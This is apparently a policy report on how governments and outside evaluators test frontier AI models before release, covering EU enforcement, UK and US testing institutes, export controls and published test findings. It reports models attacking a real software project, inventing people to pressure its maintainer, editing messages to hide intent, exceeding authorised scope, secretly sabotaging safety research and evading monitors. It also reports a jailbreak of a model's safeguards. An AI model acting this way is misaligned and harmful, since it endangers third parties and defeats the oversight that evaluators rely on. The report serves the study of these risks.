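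The Commission can choose experts through an open call, keep a standing list of them, appoint members of the scientific panel or hire contractors through public procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any AI developer, not just the one under investigation, over at least the previous 12 months. Developers may object to an expert but cannot choose a replacement.

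These rules guard against conflicts of interest more thoroughly than the Code's, but may be hard to apply while evaluators are scarce. A laboratory that tested Larkfield's model in the spring would be a doubtful choice for the Commission in the autumn, even to test a competitor's model. The rules do not automatically disqualify it, so officials will have to decide how much independence to give up in exchange for experience.

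Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access to a model is itself grounds for a fine. Larkfield, with $2 billion in revenue, could owe about $60 million, 60 times the Illinois maximum for a first violation. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider the commitments a company made under the Code.

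The Commission can also restrict sales of a model or have it withdrawn. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a violation. But developers do not need its permission to release a model, so officials have to find problems and act on them themselves. The unit in charge had a staff of 36 in the days before its powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

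### The first months of enforcement

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, but the package did not postpone enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

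During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented the whole Code as acting in good faith, so a signatory missing an outside evaluation from that period was unlikely to get into trouble. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026, six months after the Code's publication, that evaluators often received limited access and information, and little time. Model Reports go to the AI Office and not to the public, so outsiders cannot count how many signatories have relied on an exemption.

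The AI Office still prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and uses its formal powers where those are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered security, safety and copyright. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen did not tell Euractiv which companies had received them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

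In October, OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly named as two recipients of the AI Office's requests. The office had questioned them after their models broke into other organisations' systems during the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Officials had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered subjects including "external evaluation", security and the monitoring of how people use models.

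Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Either way, the incidents reveal a gap in the Code. It requires outside evaluations before a model goes on the market, but the tests a developer runs earlier can be lighter and need no outside evaluator. A model that escapes during the developer's own testing can therefore do harm before any outside evaluator has seen it.

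## How does government testing before release work?

The European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. The main British and American testing bodies have no such power. They see a model before release because its developer has agreed to give them access, and they cannot stop the release if they find problems. But American testing has been harder to describe as voluntary since June 2026, when another part of the US government used export controls against two Anthropic models and Anthropic withdrew them.

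### Two institutes and five agreements

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US Commerce Department also created an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation, saying "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", but the centre kept the job of checking AI systems for national security risks.

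The American institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements on 5 May 2026. Meta and Nvidia, which would sign the White House accord in September, were not among the five companies with agreements.

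### From delivery to feedback

CAISI's agreements allow it to test models before and after release, and to do so in classified environments. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. (NIST is the standards agency within the Commerce Department that houses CAISI.)

Testers can use a version of the model without safeguards to see what it can do, but to judge the safeguards, they need the version that the public will get. At Larkfield, the invented developer with the outdated filter test, they would need both.

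The tests differ by risk:

- For cyberattacks, testers ask the model to find and exploit flaws in computer systems built for the purpose.
- For biological and chemical weapons, they try to measure "uplift", meaning how much better someone does with the model than with other available tools.
- For loss of control, which the British institute also studies, they look for signs that a model would deceive its overseers or evade monitoring.
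- For safeguards, they attack the filters and other defences directly.

The methods are still developing. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift.

Testing a powerful model without its safeguards can be dangerous. AISI disclosed that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet and turned off key safeguards. AISI is now building new network controls and monitoring. A government that asks for a company's most dangerous model therefore has to show that it can contain the model.

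Testers give the developer feedback while there may still be time to act on it. Experts from other agencies can join CAISI's evaluations and comment through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. Companies sometimes lend staff to answer the testers' questions. NIST describes the intended result as "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to fix.

The public learns little about these tests. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, but that figure doesn't show how long the testers had or whether developers changed anything in response. In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings. He argued that publishing results helps outside researchers and steers American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator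 Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

NIST's list of recent work by the US centre for AI safety includes draft guidance and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) was therefore too sweeping when it said in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre may have stopped publishing mainly on American models, which are the ones that companies submit voluntarily.

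### The order of 2 June

Until June 2026, American testing rested on the agreements alone. Trump then signed Executive Order 14409, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to create two things. One was a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework, under which a developer could:

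1. ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore run up to the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If Larkfield planned to give its model to selected power companies on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September. But 30 days is a maximum, and Larkfield could offer only a week. The full 30 days include about 21 working days, roughly what the EU Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most tests.

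The length of the window was a political compromise. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump had planned to sign the 90-day version on 21 May but rejected it after speaking to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* takes that account from Politico, which also described a split within the administration. Sacks favoured a light touch, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on the strongest models, and a third group wanted the voluntary early look that Trump eventually chose.

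The order gives the main decision, which models are covered, to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. The director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and defence officials. The Commerce Department is consulted only on the design of the overall scheme, through NIST's director, and BGR notes that even this was added after the earlier draft. The order never mentions CAISI, although NIST had described the centre a month earlier as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing.

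The order reduced CAISI's formal role, but CAISI kept working with the companies and testing their models. Because the order focuses on cyberattacks, a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might never reach the threshold. Larkfield's biological filter would then get a government test only under a separate agreement with CAISI.

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch errors. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they depend on money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, rather than from AI developers. Such a centre could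 correct a technical mistake, but it might be a less reliable check on a decision that its sponsor wanted.

Section 3 of the order also states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This reassured developers who feared that a voluntary review would become a condition of release. However, the wording limits only what officials can do under that section, and section 5 preserves departments' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

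### Export controls on two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. On 12 June, Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

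The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the finding, reporting that less capable models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Outsiders could not easily weigh it against the government's reasoning because officials had not published or explained the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out at the time.

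Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", even though a weakness in the old ones had prompted the order. On 26 June, the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick announced officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

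The department may not have had the power to do this. The law firm Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to treat a model itself as a controlled technology and to require a licence for every foreigner regardless of country. The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the department had concluded in three advisory opinions that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to grant that power, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive.

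Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed but said a staggered release was not its preference. CAISI did further testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company announced a public release for 9 July.

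Officials and companies disagree about what to call this. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's use of "approve" for Fable a week earlier, though Fable, unlike GPT-5.6, was under a binding order. OpenAI describes its case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026).

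American testing is voluntary in that no law requires a developer to submit a model, so OpenAI could legally have refused. But the request came less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost its two newest models overnight, and OpenAI could not know what would happen if it refused. It may also have agreed with the government about the risk, or wanted good relations for other reasons. The Anthropic case shows that the government can cause a developer large losses without a public rule, and developers will take that into account when officials ask for access.

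The directive's secrecy adds to the pressure, since a company that doesn't know what prompted it has reason to accommodate the government on everything. Just Security reports speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out, because the Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. No evidence confirms or refutes this speculation.

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and a "significant" amount of computing power. Anthropic describes these promises as extending nearly two years of cooperation. The timing suggests they also helped end the dispute.

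### The framework that only some companies have seen

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and went over it with a small group of companies at the White House on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, and Nolan reports that the companies present agreed to the framework. The White House chose not to publish it and still had not done so on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders know about it through people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

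People who spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the framework covers closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration will share the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which makes tests of the safeguards more realistic but leaves developers less time to fix the problems testers find.

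During the review, the models must stay in high-security storage with detailed logs of who uses them. Employees will have limited access, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own employees. If so, a review would interrupt internal use of unreleased models, which most oversight proposals overlook. The interruption would also be expensive for a company that relies on its newest model to write code, and might discourage it from volunteering.

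There is a good case for keeping the benchmarks secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the NSA. Those reasons do not apply to the rules on eligibility, timing and the handling of results, which the EU has published for its own scheme. The framework is not classified, but an official told Axios that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

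Smaller developers complain that they cannot decide whether to join a scheme they have not read. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports fears that companies left out of the briefing will therefore not submit their models. Nolan found that some developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were unsure whether they could submit a model at all, and that some expect customers to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". A small company could therefore lose business because it was not offered a test.

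Exclusion also spares these companies the delay and expense of a review, but it may harm everyone else. The open-weight models that most concern Washington come from Chinese companies, which the framework does not cover. CAISI can test those models once they are public, but by then nobody can recall the weights.

Critics who want opposite things from AI policy both dislike the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that criticised SB 53 as too weak, says a rulebook that only technology companies have read "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries more about burdens on industry, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work in public view. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had already described the June order as voluntary in form but significant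 in the institutions it builds. Such institutions would make it easier for a later government to make the review mandatory.

### How the two testing bodies compare

| | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Power to demand a model | None | None of its own |
| Early funding | £100 million, announced in 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 |
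| Staff | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 | "Tiny", according to ABC News |
| Openness | Disclosed its own testing incident in 2026 | Publishes guidance and work on Chinese models; reportedly told to stop publishing test findings |
| Political direction | Ministers set its priorities | Some staff report informally to the White House |

The two sums cover different periods and are not current budgets, but they show how much larger Britain's initial commitment was. Money affects independence as well as quality. A tester with its own specialists and computers can design a hard test without borrowing either from the developer. Anthropic's offer of computing power will help its government testers do more, but they could lose it if their relationship with the company worsens.

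Neither body is insulated from politicians. When British ministers renamed their institute, they also told it to concentrate on security and leave aside bias and freedom of speech. The American centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By October the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

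That month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

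Closer supervision has some advantages. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems, and several agencies do share the work. A testing body with no legal power may also have more influence if its staff can speak directly to people whom companies cannot ignore. But Kratsios and Cairncross lead the same two offices that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so the officials who bargain with a company over a release would also direct the testers who supply the evidence. The White House could press for an alarming result to punish a company, or a reassuring one to get an American model on the market before a Chinese one, and outsiders could not tell because the findings are unpublished.

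### Does a tester have to stay welcome?

Supporters of voluntary access can point out that developers already hand over models without safeguards, send engineers to explain them, and let testers see systems they may never release. A company compelled by law might provide only the minimum. Agreements are also quicker to change than statutes, which matters when a new model may need a kind of test that did not exist a year earlier. Developers benefit too, because government testers can draw on classified intelligence about threats, which no private auditor could see.

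But a tester that developers can refuse has to stay on good terms with them. Suppose CAISI published a harsh report on Larkfield's filter. Larkfield could offer less time with its next model, or no model at all, and other developers would notice. The testers could avoid this without falsifying anything, by accepting four days when they needed twenty, dropping a test the company disliked, or leaving the company to announce the result. The public learned of CAISI's verdict on Fable 5 from Anthropic, in Anthropic's words.

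This kind of capture is difficult to detect. Forty completed evaluations show that companies give CAISI access, but that is equally consistent with its testers being tactful and useful or being too polite. Publishing reports that state how much time testers had and what access they were refused would help outsiders tell the difference.

A developer that withdraws from testing also faces consequences, since customers and officials will wonder what it is hiding. After June 2026 those consequences are more serious in the United States than in Britain, where companies face no comparable order. American testers may therefore have less need to please developers. But their position is stronger because developers fear a political decision, and the officials who make such decisions increasingly manage the testers too.

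Congress could give CAISI a legal right of access to companies' models. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would at least establish CAISI in law. If the centre had a right to demand Larkfield's model, it would no longer need to win the company's cooperation. But the White House could still decide what the centre published unless the law also protected its director from dismissal and required the centre to release its findings.

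## What have outside tests found, and did they change any release?

Outside testers have found safeguards that fail, models that deceive people and, in July 2026, a model that attacked a real software project during a test. Developers have repaired several flaws after outside tests, and testers have published many more warnings. But there is no public evidence that a finding by a government institute or an invited evaluator has, by itself, stopped a release.

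### The tests of 2024 and 2025

The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024. Both developers gave them limited time with the models before release. The testers set tasks in biology, hacking and software development. On 40 public hacking exercises, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. The testers also attacked Sonnet's safeguards and got past them in most cases. They published their results after the models were released, four weeks later for Sonnet and about two weeks later for o1. They did not judge whether either model was safe enough to release.

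Better evidence of repairs appeared in September 2025, when OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser for its user, and that engineers fixed them within one business day. The same month, Anthropic reported that the institutes' attacks had led it to restructure part of its safeguards. These are the developers' own accounts, but they are plausible, because a company has little reason to resist a finding when the repair is quick and makes the product easier to sell.

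Apollo Research came closer to challenging a release in 2025, when it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company. Anthropic had given Apollo that version to test. Apollo's staff placed the model in invented situations, told it to pursue a goal strongly, and watched whether it would deceive people to succeed. The model tried to write self-copying malicious programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

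Anthropic released a later version in May 2025. In the system card, a developer's report on a model's tests, the company attributed much of the behaviour to a fault that made early versions follow harmful instructions too readily. Based on its own tests, Anthropic was convinced it had fixed the fault, but it had not repeated Apollo's assessment on the final version. Anthropic had noticed the fault independently, so it might have made the same repair without Apollo's advice.

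METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, copying itself beyond human control or sabotaging its developer. METR compared the model with skilled people on software tasks, and estimated that GPT-5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It also studied the model's written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions about how it had trained the model. OpenAI released the model. Its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account of the evaluation before publication.

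### METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models are safe, usually after the models went on sale. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared at the end of October and covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic had released in May and August.

The next review, of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, also came after the model's release. Anthropic had argued that the risk of the model's own misconduct causing a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) read an unredacted copy of the report and agreed in March, but considered several of the supporting claims weak. Its main concern was that the model might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was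 more. It acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a reviewer reporting before release would not have.

METR was harsher about Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR objected that the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, but METR still found in its updated review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviews led Anthropic to change its documents, but came too late to affect the release.

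METR has also tested a company's internal defences. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use in their own work. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent. According to METR, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought it would be very hard for current models to escape detection. No release depended on this exercise, but nobody could have reached its finding by testing the public product.

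### Two opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its "most aligned model". In one of its own tests, the company gave models a difficult or impossible task and checked whether they went beyond the target they were allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

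AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and got the opposite result. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. OpenAI gave AISI access to the model's full written reasoning and let it switch off the model's hacking filters. AISI wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. In each scenario, the model had to solve a hard hacking exercise after earlier attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Another AI model simulated the network and the internet, so no attack could reach a real system.

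The testers counted how often a model attempted a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people use. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver such code in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6%, and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated the automatic reply, which told it to use its best judgement, as approval.

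Clearer instructions reduced misconduct. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked it, GPT-6 Astra acted against forbidden targets in 26 of 50 runs. When the testers added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, the model did so in 4 of 49 runs.

Both sets of figures could be accurate, since the tests were different. AISI designed its scenarios to provoke the behaviour, so 29% is not an estimate of how often the model would do this in ordinary use, and OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked much of it. GPT-6 Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation, which may have made it more reckless. But OpenAI's result suggested that the new model behaved better than its predecessor, while AISI's suggested that it behaved worse. A customer who read only the launch announcement would not have known that this question was open.

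OpenAI knew about AISI's work when it launched the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has a section on AISI's alignment tests. AISI improved its simulation after early testing, so OpenAI may not have had the final figures. AISI published the results on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). There is no public sign that the finding delayed the launch.

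AISI also tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would continue to sabotage safety research if the sabotage had begun earlier in the session. In 65% of the cases where it did, the model reasoned privately about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless. The rate for two earlier Claude models was between 5% and 8%. AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* on 1 December 2026, after OpenAI had released both models. It reported that both, with their safeguards off, broke into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted weakness.

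### The test that attacked a real project

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The testers left internet access on so the models could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

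In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on a public software project. It submitted malicious code, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But the institute admitted that several attempts came close to succeeding and had been stopped by human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

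The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI accepted part of the blame. Its staff had not told the models to leave real people alone, and a mistake in some prompts made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody was watching the runs live. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

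Poor instructions do not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged when asked that an attack would harm someone, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

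The fault appeared when Mythos 5 worked on a long, difficult task, so an assessor who only questioned the model about its limits would have been falsely reassured.

The same researchers gave eight models a version of the 100-scenario test. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or less. Of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 tried it in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also suspected more often that they were being tested, so AISI cannot tell how much they have really improved.

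Anthropic had already given Mythos 5 to selected organisations in June, so the July test could not affect its initial release. The test did change AISI's methods. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access, and AISI (2026) says a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. The institute also searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

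Anthropic told Axios that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said Anthropic was analysing the case in depth, along with incidents from its own testing programme. Because AISI and Anthropic worked closely on the investigation and both had reputations to protect, AISI is sharing the records with METR for an independent review.

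### Releases that did change

The table compares Apollo's test with three cases from 2026 in which safety or security concerns affected a release.

| Model | Who reported a problem | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, early version | Apollo Research and Anthropic's own staff | Anthropic | Anthropic released a later version |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon researchers | The Commerce Department, then Anthropic | Anthropic suspended both models for up to 18 days |
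| GPT-5.6 | Nobody, publicly | Two White House offices, then OpenAI | OpenAI limited the first release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own testers | OpenAI | OpenAI shelved the release |

An outside finding led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June, when both models were already in use. The finding came from another company, not a testing institute, and it had such a large effect only because of the export controls. The government testers' role was to help a model return to the market.

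METR and CAISI both evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before it came out, but no published result explains why the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release. Officials may have acted on a specific finding, or they may simply have been cautious after the trouble with Fable.

The clearest decision against a release was a company's own. On 28 September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. AISI published its similar finding about GPT-6 Astra on the same day. AISI's earlier work on that model may have influenced what OpenAI looked for in the next one, but there is no public evidence that it did.

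A company's own testers can test unfinished versions, repeat a test after each round of training and speak directly to the person who decides. Outsiders often arrive after the company has set a launch date. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so shelving its successor probably hurt the company less than withdrawing its best product would have. The decision shows that a developer can act on bad results without outside pressure, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a competitor were ahead.

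### What the published record leaves out

Companies publish system cards for models they release. If an outside tester persuaded a developer to abandon a model, there would probably be no system card or announcement, so the absence of known cases does not prove that this has never happened. Repairs can also go unrecorded. If government testers got past the filter on the model from Larkfield, the invented developer, and engineers fixed the filter before launch, the company's summary might report only that it worked.

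Developers can also keep unfavourable findings out of the record, because they choose which models to submit and their contracts may let them control publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. Readers might not hear about a review that a developer had blocked.

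Testers' choices also affect the published record. A dramatic failure attracts more attention than an uneventful pass, and AISI deliberately looks for conditions in which models misbehave. Its disclosure of the July incident is more credible than most because it included the institute's own mistakes. Even so, readers cannot tell from published cases how often outside testing changes a release, because that would require a list of every test that outsiders began, including tests of models that were never released.

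## How much must an outside assessor be allowed to see?

METR found the gaps in Anthropic's monitoring because one of its researchers spent weeks inside the company. Most outside assessors see far less. Some get an account and a few days to use it, while others read confidential documents but never use the model. An assessor can only find the problems that its access exposes, so a report that finds no problems means little unless readers know what access the assessor had.

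### Six kinds of access

An assessor with black-box access can only send the model requests and read its answers. This is enough to discover that a model gives dangerous advice or that a known trick gets past its filter. But if the model refuses a request, the assessor can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge, was trained to refuse, or is blocked by a filter.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers may hide this text from users. An assessor who reads it can sometimes see that a model knew an answer and withheld it, or planned to mislead someone. OpenAI let Apollo Research read the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models, for a limited time and in limited amounts, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). The written reasoning is an incomplete record of what happens inside the model, so finding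 no bad plan in it is only weak evidence that the model had none.

An assessor who tests a model without its safeguards can tell whether it is unable to do something or just refuses to do it. If Larkfield, the invented developer with the outdated filter test, turned off its filter, an assessor could find out whether the model can explain how to make a pathogen.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. A small number of examples can undo much of a model's safety training, so fine-tuning can bring out abilities that no request reveals, including some the developer believed it had removed.

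Assessors with access to a model's internals can see its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while working on a request). They can use these to search systematically for inputs that make the model fail and to look for signs of deception that never appear in its text.

None of this shows how the company made its decisions, so an assessor also needs documents, logs and access to staff. Only Larkfield's test log, for example, shows that the safety team used an earlier version of the model. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can accomplish as little as one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

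Researchers use the labels for levels of access inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as "grey-box" access, meaning partial access to the internals, while other researchers reserve it for "white-box" access, meaning full access. An assessment report should therefore list what the assessor could do instead of giving only a label.

### Are queries enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that an assessor who can only query a model will tend to miss failures that only odd inputs trigger, because there are too many possible inputs to try and the assessor must guess which ones matter. A query can prove that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can rule out failures without further assumptions.

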